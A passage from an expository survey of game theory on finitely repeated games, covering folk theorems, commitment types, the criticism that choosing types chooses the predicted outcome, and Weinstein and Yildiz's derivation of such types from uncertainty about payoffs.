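Such a game arises if only player 1 can play P. He can hold player 2 to −2, but she can't hold him below 1, his payoff from mutual defection. Suppose the target gives him 5.9 and her 0.5, which they can reach if she always cooperates and he defects in nine periods out of ten. Theorem 3 doesn't apply, because she prefers Nash play. The three-phase proof doesn't apply either, because she can't punish him in the endgame. Fudenberg and Maskin report that they proved the general case in a 1985 working paper, by a similar but more complex argument. Benoît and Krishna, whose later version of the theorem uses a different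 commitment type, also assume a Nash equilibrium above the minimax values and describe the assumption as a convenience.

### Punishments that require randomising

P is a single action, so players can see whether their opponent is carrying out the punishment. In other games, the harshest punishment is a random choice between actions. In matching pennies, for example, one player gets 1 if the two coins match and −1 if they don't. If his opponent always shows heads, he can match her every time and get 1. If she tosses her coin, he averages 0 whatever he does. She can therefore hold him to his minimax value of 0 only by randomising. He sees which side her coin shows, but not whether she tossed it.

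A punisher who is supposed to randomise but prefers one of the actions might play it every time. Fudenberg and Maskin first avoid this problem by assuming that players can observe each other's randomisation, and then show how to do without the assumption. In the infinitely repeated game, the players keep track of how much a punisher has gained by playing the actions she prefers, and they reduce her later payoff by the same amount. This makes her indifferent between the actions, so she is willing to randomise. If she takes an action that should never occur in the punishment, the others can see it and punish her. Fudenberg and Maskin give the full proof for games that satisfy the condition on payoffs described next. For two-player infinite games in general, they only sketch a different reward, a small chance of switching from punishment to Nash play.

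### Three or more players

The three-phase proof works because two players can minimax each other at the same time. With three players this may be impossible, because the actions that hold player 1 to his minimax value may not hold players 2 and 3 to theirs. For infinite games, Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the others minimax only the player who deviated. Everyone then moves to a new plan that gives each punisher a small bonus, slightly more than before, but gives the offender none. The prospect of this bonus makes the punishers willing to carry out a punishment that may hurt them more than it hurts him.

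The construction requires full dimensionality, which means that with *n* players, the set of individually rational payoffs must have *n* dimensions. For three players, the set must be a solid region rather than a surface or a line. Inside that region, the construction can raise one player's payoff a little without changing anyone else's, so it can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender.

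The earlier game in which three players score only by all choosing the same action violates the condition. All three always receive the same payoff, so the set of possible payoffs is a line. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game averages less than 1/4. Each player has two actions and chooses the first with some probability, and at least two of the three probabilities must be on the same side of 1/2. The third player can choose the action that the other two favour, and all three then match with probability at least 1/4.

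Let *a* be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. Some player can always get at least 1/4 in the current period, by deviating if necessary, and his average payoff from the next period on is at least *a*. With discount factor δ, the equilibrium must therefore give him at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*. This holds for equilibria with averages arbitrarily close to *a*, so *a* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, which implies *a* ≥ 1/4.

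Fudenberg and Maskin note that full dimensionality would let them extend Theorem 4 to three or more players, but they don't print the proof. Later work weakened this condition. Benoît and Krishna explain that Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) traced the difficulty to games in which two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoff is an increasing linear function of the other's. Wen (1994) handled these games by raising the minimax value to an "effective" one, because punishers must hold down whichever of the players with equivalent payoffs can gain the most by deviating. In the matching game the effective minimax value is 1/4, which the players reach when each tosses a fair coin. Benoît and Krishna use effective minimax values to prove a finite-horizon folk theorem with incomplete information for any number of players. When players have equivalent payoffs, the theorem covers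 every feasible payoff above the effective minimax values, but not those between the ordinary and effective values.

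## The criticism that choosing the types chooses the answer

Fudenberg and Maskin can reach nearly every outcome because they choose the commitment type to suit the outcome they want. Critics object that the modeller is assuming the outcome he then predicts.

The objection has less force against the earlier result of Kreps and colleagues. In their model, a small chance that a player is committed to tit for tat leads to long cooperation in every sequential equilibrium, so anyone who accepts that players have this doubt has to accept the conclusion. Fudenberg and Maskin show only that some doubt exists under which some equilibrium leads to the chosen outcome. If two players spent most of a long game harming each other, as in the three-action example with an average payoff of 0, this would be evidence against a model in which the players' only doubt concerns tit for tat, but it could not be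 evidence against Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, because they can supply a type for any individually rational outcome.

### Four choices

The modeller chooses which types exist, how likely each is relative to the others, what players believe after an unexpected move, and which equilibrium they play. Each of these choices can change the outcome.

The list of types matters most, but normal players do not always copy the behaviour assumed for the unusual types. If the only unusual type always cooperates, normal players still defect throughout. An unusual type affects normal players only if they have something to gain by staying on good terms with him. This is why Fudenberg and Maskin's types follow the target and also punish departures from it.

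Once the list contains more than one unusual type, their relative probabilities matter, even if the types and their total probability stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1, suppose that only player 1 may be unusual, with a total probability of 0.01. He may be a grim cooperator, who cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever, or an unconditional cooperator, who never defects. If player 2 defects from the start, she gains 1 per period against the unconditional cooperator, because she gets 6 instead of 5. Against the grim cooperator she loses 4 in every period after the first, because she gets 1 instead of 5. Defecting is therefore better for her if the unconditional cooperator is more than four times as likely as the grim one. If the unconditional cooperator has probability 0.009 and the grim cooperator 0.001, mutual defection from the first period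 is a sequential equilibrium, however long the game lasts. With the probabilities swapped, both normal players cooperate in every sequential equilibrium as long as at least 173 periods remain and nobody has defected.

Theorem 4 depends on off-path beliefs, since it fails if players conclude that anyone who departs from the equilibrium path is normal. Fudenberg and Maskin write that their choice of beliefs "was not arbitrary" because the theorem would otherwise be false. That shows the result requires these beliefs, but not that players would hold them.

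Finally, a single game can have several equilibria. In the ten-period prisoner's dilemma with a 1 per cent chance of a grim cooperator, normal players may cooperate at first or defect from the start.

The results so far differ in how many of these choices they require. Each has only one unusual type per player, so none requires choosing the relative probabilities of a player's unusual types.

| | Unusual type | Off-path beliefs | Equilibria |
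|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and colleagues | Tit for tat | Any consistent beliefs | Cooperation until the endgame in all of them |
| Theorem 3 in the prisoner's dilemma | Fitted to the target | Any consistent beliefs | Target play until the endgame in all of them |
| Theorem 4 | Fitted to the target | A player who departs in the transition is certainly committed | Target play in at least one |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the criticism applies only to the choice of type, but for targets worse than Nash play, it also applies to the beliefs and the equilibrium.

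### What the critics say

Aumann and Sorin (1989) argue in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* that even the result of Kreps and colleagues is weaker than it could be. They call it important but object that tit for tat is "put in with small probability, and comes out with probability 1". They would have preferred a model in which the unusual player might follow any strategy, with a proof that normal players settle on something close to tit for tat. Such a proof would show that tit for tat prevails over other strategies, which Kreps and colleagues did not allow the unusual player. Aumann and Sorin's own theorem goes some way towards this, for players with common interests and unusual types with short memories.

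Weinstein and Yildiz call the predictions of the whole literature on reputation "highly sensitive" to the set of commitment types, and cite Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem as the demonstration. They add that their own models, which replace commitment types with players who are uncertain about payoffs, have the same sensitivity.

The sensitivity is smaller in games where the players want the same thing. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, attributes the 1982 result to "carefully chosen incomplete information" and looks for a case where the types can be chosen less carefully. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 100 in every period. Both do better the higher the number they match on, and both lose if they don't match. With a small probability, a player is stuck for the whole game on one number, which could be any number up to 100.

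Suppose the game lasts 20 periods, a mismatch costs 500, and the players expect to match on 5 in every period, which would earn each of them 100 in total. If player 1 picks 100 instead, player 2 concludes that he will keep picking it and does the same. Player 1 loses 500 once and then gets 100 in each of the other 19 periods, for a total of 1,400. Matching on any number below 70 throughout can't be an equilibrium either, because it would earn him less than 1,400. As the game gets longer, the average payoff in every pure-strategy equilibrium approaches 100. Player 2 has no reason to resist the deception, because she benefits from it too.

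But the details of the uncertainty matter again with four players. If one of them switches to 100, the other three may prefer to stay together on 5, even if they are sure that he is stuck. Rasmusen therefore has to assume instead that a player is stuck on exactly 100 with a definite probability. A player who switches then has some chance of finding a partner, and if enough periods remain, that chance makes up for what he loses by switching.

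### The defence: judge an outcome by the type it needs

Fudenberg and Maskin stated the problem themselves. They argued that the first models of reputation lose their apparent advantage over infinitely repeated games once the modeller can vary the form of irrationality. The apparent advantage was that these models had far fewer equilibria.

They nevertheless saw a use for the approach. A modeller who is willing to say which forms of irrationality are plausible can argue for or against an equilibrium by judging the type it requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, equal cooperation requires a small chance of a grim cooperator. The unequal bargain set by the coin toss requires a small chance that player 2 is committed to being exploited in half of the periods. The average of 0 in the three-action game requires a small chance of players committed to harming each other five times out of eight. Many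 people would find the first type more plausible than the other two. If so, they would have a reason to expect equal cooperation, and could use the freedom to choose types to compare outcomes.

This defence works only if different outcomes need different types. Benoît and Krishna call the hope that they do "mistaken", because they can support every outcome with the same type.

### A long game followed by an endgame

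Benoît and Krishna divide a repeated game into a long first part and an endgame. The endgame can take any form, and only the size of the threat it contains matters. An endgame has a threat of size *M* if it has one good equilibrium and, for each player, another equilibrium that gives that player at least *M* less. The players can then agree to play the good equilibrium if everyone has kept to the plan, and otherwise the equilibrium that is worse for whoever departed from it. All of these are equilibria, so no player has to act against his own interest to carry out the threat.

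Their main theorem states that for every stage game there is an *M* such that, if the endgame has a threat of size *M*, the equilibrium payoffs of the whole game approach every individually rational payoff as the first part gets longer and the players become more patient. With three or more players, the theorem uses the effective minimax values described earlier. The threat doesn't have to grow with the length of the game, because it only has to prevent unravelling in the last periods of the first part. Ordinary punishments can deter earlier departures.

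The required threat can be small. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1, so an endgame with a threat of 4 is more than enough to make players cooperate in the period before it. They will then cooperate in the period before that, and so on back to the start. If they cooperate for 20 periods, they get 5 per period. Defecting in all 20 periods is also an equilibrium, and it gives them 1 per period. The 20 periods and the endgame together therefore form a longer endgame with a threat of at least 80. The modeller can make the threat as large as he likes by adding more periods, and a large enough threat can support any individually rational outcome in the periods before this longer endgame.

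Almost any doubt about types can therefore lead to a folk theorem if it allows two equilibria, one better for everybody than the other. The ten-period game with a grim cooperator has such a pair. A normal player expects 31.25 in the cooperative equilibrium and 10.05 in the one where normal players defect from the start, so the threat of the worse equilibrium is a loss of 21.2.

If 990 periods come before these ten, and everyone knows that both players are normal during them, the 1 per cent doubt concerns only the players' types in the last ten. The players can cooperate for the 990 periods, or they can follow the coin toss that lets player 1 exploit player 2 half of the time. Player 2 gains at most 1 by refusing to be exploited in period 990, but loses 21.2 in the endgame. If the same doubt exists from the first period of a 1,000-period game, however, both normal players cooperate in every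 sequential equilibrium until 150 periods remain. A commitment type designed for equal cooperation can thus support exploitation if the doubt about him starts late enough. Choosing the types includes choosing when the doubt begins, and intuition about which characters are plausible helps little with that.

### One indifferent type for every target

In Benoît and Krishna's own construction, the unusual player is indifferent among all outcomes, so any plan is a best reply for him. During the endgame, each player is independently indifferent in this way with probability ε.

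In the first period of a *Q*-period endgame, the players are supposed to produce a chosen outcome, which can be any individually rational one. If they do, they play the stage game's Nash equilibrium for the remaining *Q* − 1 periods. If one of them deviates, an indifferent opponent holds him to his minimax value until the end. A normal opponent may do the same for a while but is free to stop, and once he stops, everyone switches to Nash play.

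In the three-action game, let the outcome for the first period be the public draw with an average payoff of 0. With 2 added to every payoff, as before, the minimax value is 0, the Nash payoff is 3, the best payoff is 8 and the target is 2. When ε is 0.01, Benoît and Krishna's two bounds are:

- Conforming yields 2 + 3(*Q* − 1).
- Departing yields at most 8 + 0.99 × (8 + 3(*Q* − 2)).

In the second bound, the player gets 8 when he departs. With probability 0.01 his opponent is indifferent and he gets nothing more. Otherwise he gets at most 8 in the period when the opponent stops punishing and 3 in each of the other remaining periods. Conforming is better when *Q* is greater than 366. With 367 periods, conforming yields 1,100 and departing yields at most 1,099.97.

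The true requirement is much lower. In this game, a player gains at most 1 by deviating from whatever the public draw calls for. A normal opponent then switches immediately to Nash play, since punishing would only cost him money. An indifferent opponent punishes, which takes 3 from the player in each of the other *Q* − 1 periods. A 1 per cent chance of this punishment outweighs the gain once *Q* reaches 35.

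This endgame has several equilibria, including one where both players play C in the first period and D afterwards, and one where they play D throughout. Each player's payoffs in these two equilibria differ by 4, which is more than the threat of 1 needed here. One endgame of 367 periods, or 35 by the tighter calculation, can therefore support every individually rational outcome in a sufficiently long game before it, with the same type and the same probability for all of them. In games where one such block gives too small a threat, Benoît and Krishna join several together and draw the types afresh for each.

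The construction also doesn't need Theorem 4's assumption about beliefs after an early departure. Nature draws the unusual types only at the end, so early behaviour can't reveal them. At Fudenberg's suggestion, Benoît and Krishna describe their players as at risk of "senility" rather than irrationality.

### How much the indifferent type proves

The indifferent player has no preference among outcomes, but his actions depend on the equilibrium. Suppose the players have cooperated in every period of the first part. If the plan was to cooperate, an indifferent player starts the endgame with C. If the plan was to follow the coin toss, steady cooperation was a departure, and he starts with D. The modeller therefore still has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin write this into the commitment type, while Benoît and Krishna leave it to the equilibrium, which moves the modeller's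 freedom from the list of types to the choice among equilibria.

It would not help a defender of Fudenberg and Maskin much to continue judging equilibria by what the unusual player does instead of by what he wants. As long as everyone keeps to the plan, the indifferent player can behave identically in the endgame whether the plan was equal cooperation, exploitation or mutual harm. The equilibria differ only in which earlier histories he treats as violations, and normal players treat the same histories as violations, so his behaviour offers no separate ground for preferring one plan to another.

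A better reason to doubt the construction is that it depends on exact indifference. The single indifferent type can support every outcome only because he has no reason, however weak, to prefer one action to another. Suppose instead that he cares about the stage payoffs a thousandth as much as a normal player does. His preferences are then the same as a normal player's, because multiplying every payoff by 0.001 doesn't change which action is best. Punishing lowers his payoff and nothing makes up for the loss, so by backward induction everyone in the three-action game plays D throughout. If he instead gets some tiny satisfaction from carrying out one particular plan, he is a commitment type again, and different targets may need different plans.

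This weakens Benoît and Krishna's answer as a claim about which doubts people are likely to have, though it is still a valid answer to the claim that each outcome needs its own kind of irrationality. The same problem also makes the model less useful for prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that a player is Fudenberg and Maskin's grim cooperator from the first period at least forces normal players to cooperate. With a small chance that a player is indifferent, normal players may cooperate, exploit one another or defect throughout.

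### Threats without unusual types

Benoît and Krishna's main theorem does not require the threat to come from uncertainty about the players. In one of their examples, two players with a joint bank account play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays nothing, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other loses 3. At the start, each deposits a sum that will grow to 4 by the end. After the last period, they each announce how to divide the 8, and they get the money only if their announcements agree. Splitting it equally is an equilibrium, and so is giving everything to one player. A player who defects in the last period therefore gains 3 but can lose the 4 from an equal split. The original deposits are tiny if the game is long enough.

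They suggest that a gold watch on retirement may serve the same purpose, since it is worth little compared with a lifetime's wages but may outweigh what an employee could gain by misbehaving in the last few weeks. Guilt would work too. In the same prisoner's dilemma, if guilt lowers a player's payoff by 3 for defecting after long cooperation, it cancels the gain.

Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, develop a related idea without pooling money. After each period, every player may deposit a fixed sum with a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end of the game unless somebody has departed from the plan. Deposits are voluntary, but refusing to make one counts as a departure. With enough patience and a long enough game, this supports any payoff that gives each player more than the worst Nash equilibrium of the stage game would. The deposits earn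 no interest, so making them is costly to impatient players. Because players pay in small instalments, this cost stays bounded as the game gets longer, while the total at stake at the end keeps growing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two or three periods can be enough.

A deposit of this kind plays the same role as the indifferent type and supports many outcomes for the same reason. But an outsider can check whether the players have made deposits and the terms for getting them back, while it is much harder to verify a 1 per cent chance that a player is secretly indifferent.

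A slight vagueness about probabilities can also create a threat. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *Repetition and cooperation*, assumes that players can leave the odds of their own actions unclear, for instance by drawing from an urn whose exact contents nobody knows, and that everyone judges such a draw by the odds that are worst for them. In one three-player example, the stage game has a unique Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 1.5. In that equilibrium, player 2 tosses a fair coin, and player 3 gets 1 for heads and 2 for tails. If the others know only that the chance of heads is between 49 and 51 per cent, player 3 judges her payoff to be 1.49. Playing with this vaguer toss is also an equilibrium, so the players can threaten to lower her payoff by 0.01 per period.

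After 101 periods the loss exceeds 1, which is the most player 3 can gain by refusing once to accept a payoff of 0 that gives the others 6 each. She will therefore agree to take 0 near the end of the game if a long stretch of ordinary play follows. Players 1 and 2 then also have something to lose, the payoffs of 6, and all three players can approach an average of 2 each even though everyone is normal and certain that the others are too.

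Demeze-Jouatsa's thesis, *Essays on finitely repeated games*, adds that the harshest punishment is to say nothing about one's intentions, because a cautious opponent then expects the worst. In another three-player game, ordinary random punishments can push a player's payoff no lower than 0, but saying nothing pushes it down to −0.5.

Vagueness doesn't help in every game. Demeze-Jouatsa proves that a folk theorem holds only if each player has more than one possible equilibrium payoff once vague actions are available. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition. Defecting is strictly better whatever the odds of the other player's actions, so there is still only one equilibrium, and cooperation unravels as before.

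### When every nearby game counts

Critics object that Fudenberg and Maskin show only that some suitable game exists, but this might be enough for a modeller who is unsure of the payoffs. In *Perturbed finitely repeated games*, Marlats (2019) considers long finite games whose payoffs may change temporarily from time to time, with an arbitrarily small probability. Marlats argues that such a modeller may not want to reject an outcome if it is an equilibrium of some game arbitrarily close to his own. By this standard, when the game is long enough, essentially the only robust prediction is the set of all feasible and individually rational payoffs, which includes the payoffs from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

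This avoids the charge of choosing the answer, because Marlats doesn't single out any one outcome, but the resulting prediction excludes hardly anything. It also relies on a particular definition of robustness. A stricter definition requires a prediction to hold in every nearby game, so a set of outcomes that each need a different nearby game would not qualify.

It also matters how closeness between games is defined. In Marlats's model payoff changes must be rare, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz consider changes that must be small. Suppose it is common knowledge that every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma differs from its value in the table by less than 0.5. Defecting is then still better than cooperating in every version that anyone considers possible, so backward induction still applies and the players defect throughout, however long the game is. A rare change can support cooperation only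 if it is large enough to make someone willing to cooperate for its own sake.

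## Whether commitment types can be derived from uncertainty about payoffs

A commitment type follows his plan whatever the stage payoffs are, and nothing in the repeated game explains why. The modeller can give the tit-for-tat player a payoff of 1 for following tit for tat and 0 for anything else, but this only restates the plan as a preference. Unlike a normal player's total payoff, this payoff is also not a sum of stage payoffs. The folk theorem for finite games would be easier to accept if the unusual players were ordinary maximisers who had different stage payoffs or were unsure of them. Uncertainty about stage payoffs is common, but few people expect to meet someone who will punish them for 1,201 periods at his own expense.

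### Changing the stage payoffs directly

The simplest attempt is to change only player 1's stage payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that the only commitment types this produces play the same action in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, these types are the unconditional cooperator, whom a normal player 1 gains nothing by imitating, and the unconditional defector, whom he can imitate only by defecting.

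As long as everyone knows that player 2 is normal, it doesn't help to give player 1 payoffs that make his best action depend on hers. In the last period, she defects whatever has happened. He plays his best action against defection, which doesn't depend on the past either unless he is exactly indifferent between actions. Neither player can therefore influence the last period by what they do in the one before, so she defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

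The uncertainty must therefore be about both players' payoffs, as it was when Kreps and colleagues showed that long cooperation is possible between players who might each prefer mutual cooperation to defecting while the other cooperates.

### A player who copies because he is learning

Weinstein and Yildiz let some players be unsure of their own stage payoffs. Everyone still knows that the players repeat the same stage game and that each maximises the sum of his stage payoffs. But a player who doesn't know which action is best for him may learn it from what his opponent does, and he can then seem to be following a fixed rule.

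Take a game of two periods in which player 1's payoff depends only on his own action. He considers two cases equally likely.

| | His payoff from cooperating | His payoff from defecting | What player 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | 3 | 0 | Cooperates in both periods |
| **Case B** | 1 | 2 | Defects in both periods |

Player 2's own payoffs make her cooperate in case A and defect in case B. In period 1 player 1 cooperates, because his average payoff is 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. He doesn't observe his payoff, but he can infer the case from her move. In period 2 he therefore copies her period 1 move, so his plan is tit for tat. It earns him 4.5 on average, and the next best plan, cooperating in both periods, earns 4.

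Tit for tat is this player's only rationalizable plan. A plan is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every plan that is not a best reply to any belief about the remaining plans. Any plan a type follows in equilibrium is rationalizable, so a type with only one rationalizable plan follows it in every equilibrium.

With three periods, player 1 needs four cases, one for each pair of moves that player 2 can make in the first two periods. The table shows how much more player 1 gets per period from cooperating than from defecting.

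| Player 2's first two moves | His gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 4 |
| Cooperates, defects | −1 |
| Defects, cooperates | 1 |
| Defects, defects | −2 |

The average of all four numbers is 0.5, so he starts by cooperating. If she cooperates in period 1, the two remaining cases average 1.5 and he cooperates again. If she defects, the other two cases remain, which average −0.5, and he defects. By period 3 he knows which case he is in, and his best action is the one she has just played.

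In two of these cases player 2 has to change her action after the first period. She does so because she is learning too, and takes player 1's first move as evidence about her own payoffs. If he departs from his plan, she repeats her last action from then on, so he learns nothing more from her. Her beliefs involve further types of player 1, and each additional period requires another layer of types. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"*, prove by induction that this construction works for any number of periods.

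### Plans that learning cannot explain

Learning about payoffs cannot explain some plans. For example, suppose a player defects in period 1 and cooperates in period 2 whatever he sees in between. If cooperating is best for him whatever he learns, it was already best in period 1.

For such plans, Weinstein and Yildiz add a reward. Suppose player 1 gets 0.2 whenever he cooperates and 0.8 whenever player 2 cooperates, and he believes that she will cooperate in period 2 only if he defects in period 1. She reacts this way because she takes his move as evidence about her payoffs. By defecting in period 1, he gives up 0.2 but gains 0.8 in period 2. Defecting again in period 2 would gain him nothing, so he cooperates.

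The general construction combines the reward with learning. Before the last period, the player follows his plan mainly because his opponent will reward him at the end for doing so. In the last period no later reward is possible, but by then he has learned which action is right for him. Weinstein and Yildiz choose his beliefs so that this is always the action his plan prescribes.

The payoff for taking the right action has to be small enough that the player won't depart from the plan before the last period to get it. In the ten-period prisoner's dilemma, 0.05 for the right action and 0.95 for the final reward work. If he departs early, his chance of the reward falls from 1 to at most 1/2, which lowers his expected payoff from the reward by at least 0.475. He can gain back at most 0.45 by taking better actions.

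For every plan in a finite game, there is therefore a payoff type for whom it is the only rationalizable plan. Weinstein and Yildiz call this type a twin. The twin can choose any action, and follows the plan because it maximises his expected sum of stage payoffs.

### Making the new types rare

The twin's behaviour depends on his beliefs about peculiar opponents. But in a reputation model, nearly every opponent should be normal, and all players should derive their beliefs from the same prior. Weinstein and Yildiz first adjust the beliefs of the twin and the new types slightly, so that a common prior can produce them. The twin's plan stays the same, because its uniqueness depends on finitely many layers of beliefs and still holds when those beliefs change slightly.

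They then add these types to the original game with very small probability. In the tit-for-tat model with ε at 1 per cent, the prior could look like this.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 98.99% |
| Twin of the tit-for-tat type | Normal | 1.00% |
| Twin or a new type | New type | 0.01% |

A normal player 2 gives the twin a probability of exactly 1 per cent, the same as she gave the tit-for-tat type in the original game. The twin is almost certain that player 2 is normal and gives the new types a probability of at most about 1 per cent, but his plan has to depend on those types.

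Weinstein and Yildiz achieve this by setting the twin's stage payoffs to zero, whatever anyone does, if player 2 is normal. His choices then affect his payoffs only if she is one of the new types, so he acts as though she were. When she cooperates, he thinks she is probably normal, in which case his choice doesn't matter. But if she isn't normal, her cooperation is evidence that cooperating is best for him, so he cooperates.

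This resembles Benoît and Krishna's indifferent player, whose behaviour could change as soon as he had the slightest preference between actions. The twin is less fragile because he strictly prefers his plan when he faces a new type, so he keeps to it even if his payoffs against a normal player differ a little from zero. In the two-period example, tit for tat earns him 0.5 more than his next best plan against the new types. If he gives them a probability of 1 per cent, he switches only if the other plan earns him at least 0.005 more against a normal player.

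That allowance shrinks as the new types become rarer. The twin is rational but unusual, because he cares very little about the outcome of the game he is almost certainly playing.

### What changes for the normal players

Nothing changes for the normal players, because they assign the same probabilities as before to each other and to the unusual player, who still plays tit for tat. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the normal players' possible behaviour is the same in both games under a wide range of solution concepts, and they extend the result to any number of players, each of whom may be unusual.

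For sequential equilibrium, Weinstein and Yildiz need an additional assumption about off-path beliefs. They assume that if player 1 makes a move that fits none of his unusual types, player 2 concludes that he is normal. This follows automatically in the original game because the tit-for-tat type can't make such a move, but the twin can.

The assumption suits Theorem 3, where a player who departs first looks normal anyway. But Theorem 4 is false if players conclude that everyone who departs is normal. The equivalence seems to cover Theorem 4 only if the commitment types make occasional mistakes in both of the first two phases, because every departure in those phases then fits some unusual type. Weinstein and Yildiz can handle such types by treating a player who randomises as a mixture of players who don't.

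Observing play would hardly help to tell the two models apart. In their supplement, Weinstein and Yildiz show that the probability of any outcome differs between the models by at most (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε), where ε′ is the probability in the new game that the players are not both normal. With the numbers above, ε′ is 1.01 per cent and the difference is at most about 1 in 9,900. The modeller can make it smaller still. An experimenter therefore can't determine from play alone whether a cooperative subject is committed to tit for tat or is trying to work out his own payoffs, and would have to find out what he believes.

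The derivation answers the complaint that commitment types are irrational, but it leaves the modeller as free as before to choose the outcome. It can produce a rational type who plays like a grim cooperator, and also one who lets himself be exploited in half of the periods. The derivation may even weaken Fudenberg and Maskin's defence, which was to judge an outcome by the plausibility of the type it needs. Most people have some idea of how likely they are to meet a grim cooperator, but it is much harder to judge the chance of meeting someone with several layers of specific beliefs about payoffs he doesn't know.

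### The same freedom in infinite games

In infinitely repeated games, doubt about stage payoffs can even leave the normal players only one possible outcome. Weinstein and Yildiz (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, start from a game with known payoffs and patient players. They then change the players' beliefs so that each player's beliefs about the payoffs, about the others' beliefs, and so on, up to any chosen number of layers, stay close to the original ones. Everyone still knows the discount factor and that the game is repeated. For essentially every individually rational payoff, some such change makes an outcome with that payoff the only rationalizable one.

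They also ensure that the players expect this outcome, which earlier results of this kind did not. Suppose tit for tat is a player's only rationalizable plan in a two-period prisoner's dilemma, and his beliefs are close to those of a normal player. He starts out nearly certain that defecting is better. He will cooperate in period 2 only if the other player's cooperation in period 1 changes his mind, which requires that he thought it unlikely beforehand. Two such players would cooperate in both periods, although each thought this outcome unlikely.

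The result undermines attempts to narrow the folk theorem by preferring some equilibria to others. A researcher who knows the players' beliefs only up to some number of layers can't safely exclude any of these outcomes, since any one of them might be the only possible outcome. Each version of the beliefs allows only one outcome, so two of the modeller's four choices, equilibrium and off-path beliefs, no longer matter here, and the outcome depends entirely on the choice of types.

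### When everyone knows the payoffs approximately

All these constructions need some players whose stage payoffs differ substantially from the normal ones. Weinstein and Yildiz prove an opposite result for dominance-solvable stage games, in which repeatedly removing actions that are never best replies leaves each player with only one action. In the prisoner's dilemma and the three-action game used for Theorem 4, for example, that action is D.

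Each game of this kind has a margin such that, if it is common knowledge that all stage payoffs are within that margin of the original ones, the repeated game has a unique sequential equilibrium. In that equilibrium, every type plays the one-shot solution after every history. The margin doesn't depend on the number of periods, the probability of unusual types or their beliefs.

Each removed action gives a lower payoff than the best reply, by at least some fixed amount, as long as the other players use only actions not yet removed. If the margin is less than half the smallest of these amounts, the removed action is still worse even when its payoff rises by the full margin and the better action's payoff falls by as much.

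Suppose that in some equilibrium a player sometimes takes an action other than the one-shot solution. Consider one of the latest histories where this happens and, among the actions outside the solution that players might take there, one eliminated in the earliest round. The player who takes it expects the one-shot solution in all later periods whatever he does now, so only his current payoff matters to him. He also expects nobody to take an action eliminated in an earlier round than his. Another action would therefore give him a higher current payoff, so his strategy isn't a best reply, which contradicts equilibrium.

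Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is always better by 1, so this gives the limit of 0.5 used earlier. In the three-action game, D beats C by only 0.5 when the opponent plays P, which reduces the limit to 0.25. If everyone knows that game's payoffs to within 0.25, the average of 0 that Theorem 4 supports is impossible, however long the game lasts.

The limit of 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma is no stricter than necessary. If payoffs may be off by 0.6, a player might get 5.6 from mutual cooperation and 5.4 from defecting alone. He would then prefer mutual cooperation, like the players Kreps and colleagues used to show that long cooperation was possible.

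A bound on payoffs thus removes the modeller's freedom to choose types, but it also removes the reputation effect the models were meant to explain. The assumption is also strong, because everyone must be certain of the bound, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. A 1 per cent chance of a twin violates it, since the twin's payoffs against a normal player are all zero. Between the two extremes, Weinstein and Yildiz say only that the variation needed for a commitment type may depend on the game and the type.

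### Players who know their own payoffs

In many situations, limiting what players can be ignorant of would be more natural than limiting how much their payoffs can vary. A seller usually knows her own costs, although her customers don't. Game theorists say a model has "personal types" if it is common knowledge that each player knows his own payoffs. The twin violates this condition in two ways. He doesn't know which action is best for him, and his payoffs depend on which type of player 2 he faces.

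Weinstein and Yildiz report that some plans that change over time can still be a type's only rationalizable plan under this condition, but they don't know whether all can. For example, suppose that in each period of a two-period game player 1 gets 1 if his action matches player 2's and 0 otherwise, and that he knows this. He believes there is a 0.6 probability that her payoffs make her cooperate in both periods and a 0.4 probability that they make her defect in both. He then plays tit for tat even though he is certain of his own payoffs, cooperating in period 1 because she is more likely to cooperate and copying her move in period 2.

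The difficulty comes when the modeller tries to make those opponents rare. If player 1 is 99 per cent sure that player 2 is normal, he mostly wants to match what a normal player 2 does. If a normal player 2 would cooperate in period 1 and defect in period 2, he will do the same, so he no longer plays tit for tat. Weinstein and Yildiz avoided this problem by making the twin's payoffs zero against a normal player 2, but this isn't possible if the twin's payoffs can't depend on player 2's type. They leave open whether some other technique would work with a common prior.

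*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang 2026) provides tools relevant to part of this question. Earlier general results assumed that players consider a very rich set of payoffs possible. Wang drops this assumption and lets the modeller specify what each player knows about the payoffs. Slight changes in beliefs can then single out any given rationalizable plan if and only if each such plan is the only rationalizable one for some type with the same knowledge. One can check this condition by solving finite optimisation problems.

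Wang applies the method to signalling games and to games where a player may be able to observe the other's action, but not to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The method also measures small changes by how similar the players' beliefs are, whereas in a reputation model the unusual types must have a small prior probability. Even a favourable answer would therefore show that there are twins who know their payoffs, but not that these twins can be rare.

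### Reputation without a committed seller

*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) imposes the condition from the start. It studies an infinitely repeated game between a patient seller and a sequence of buyers who each buy at most once. In each period a buyer decides whether to trust the seller, who then chooses high or low effort. If the buyer doesn't trust her, both get 0. Low effort gives the seller 1, and high effort gives her 1 minus its cost. Only she knows the cost, which never changes. It is positive for every type, so every type is tempted to betray a buyer who trusts her.

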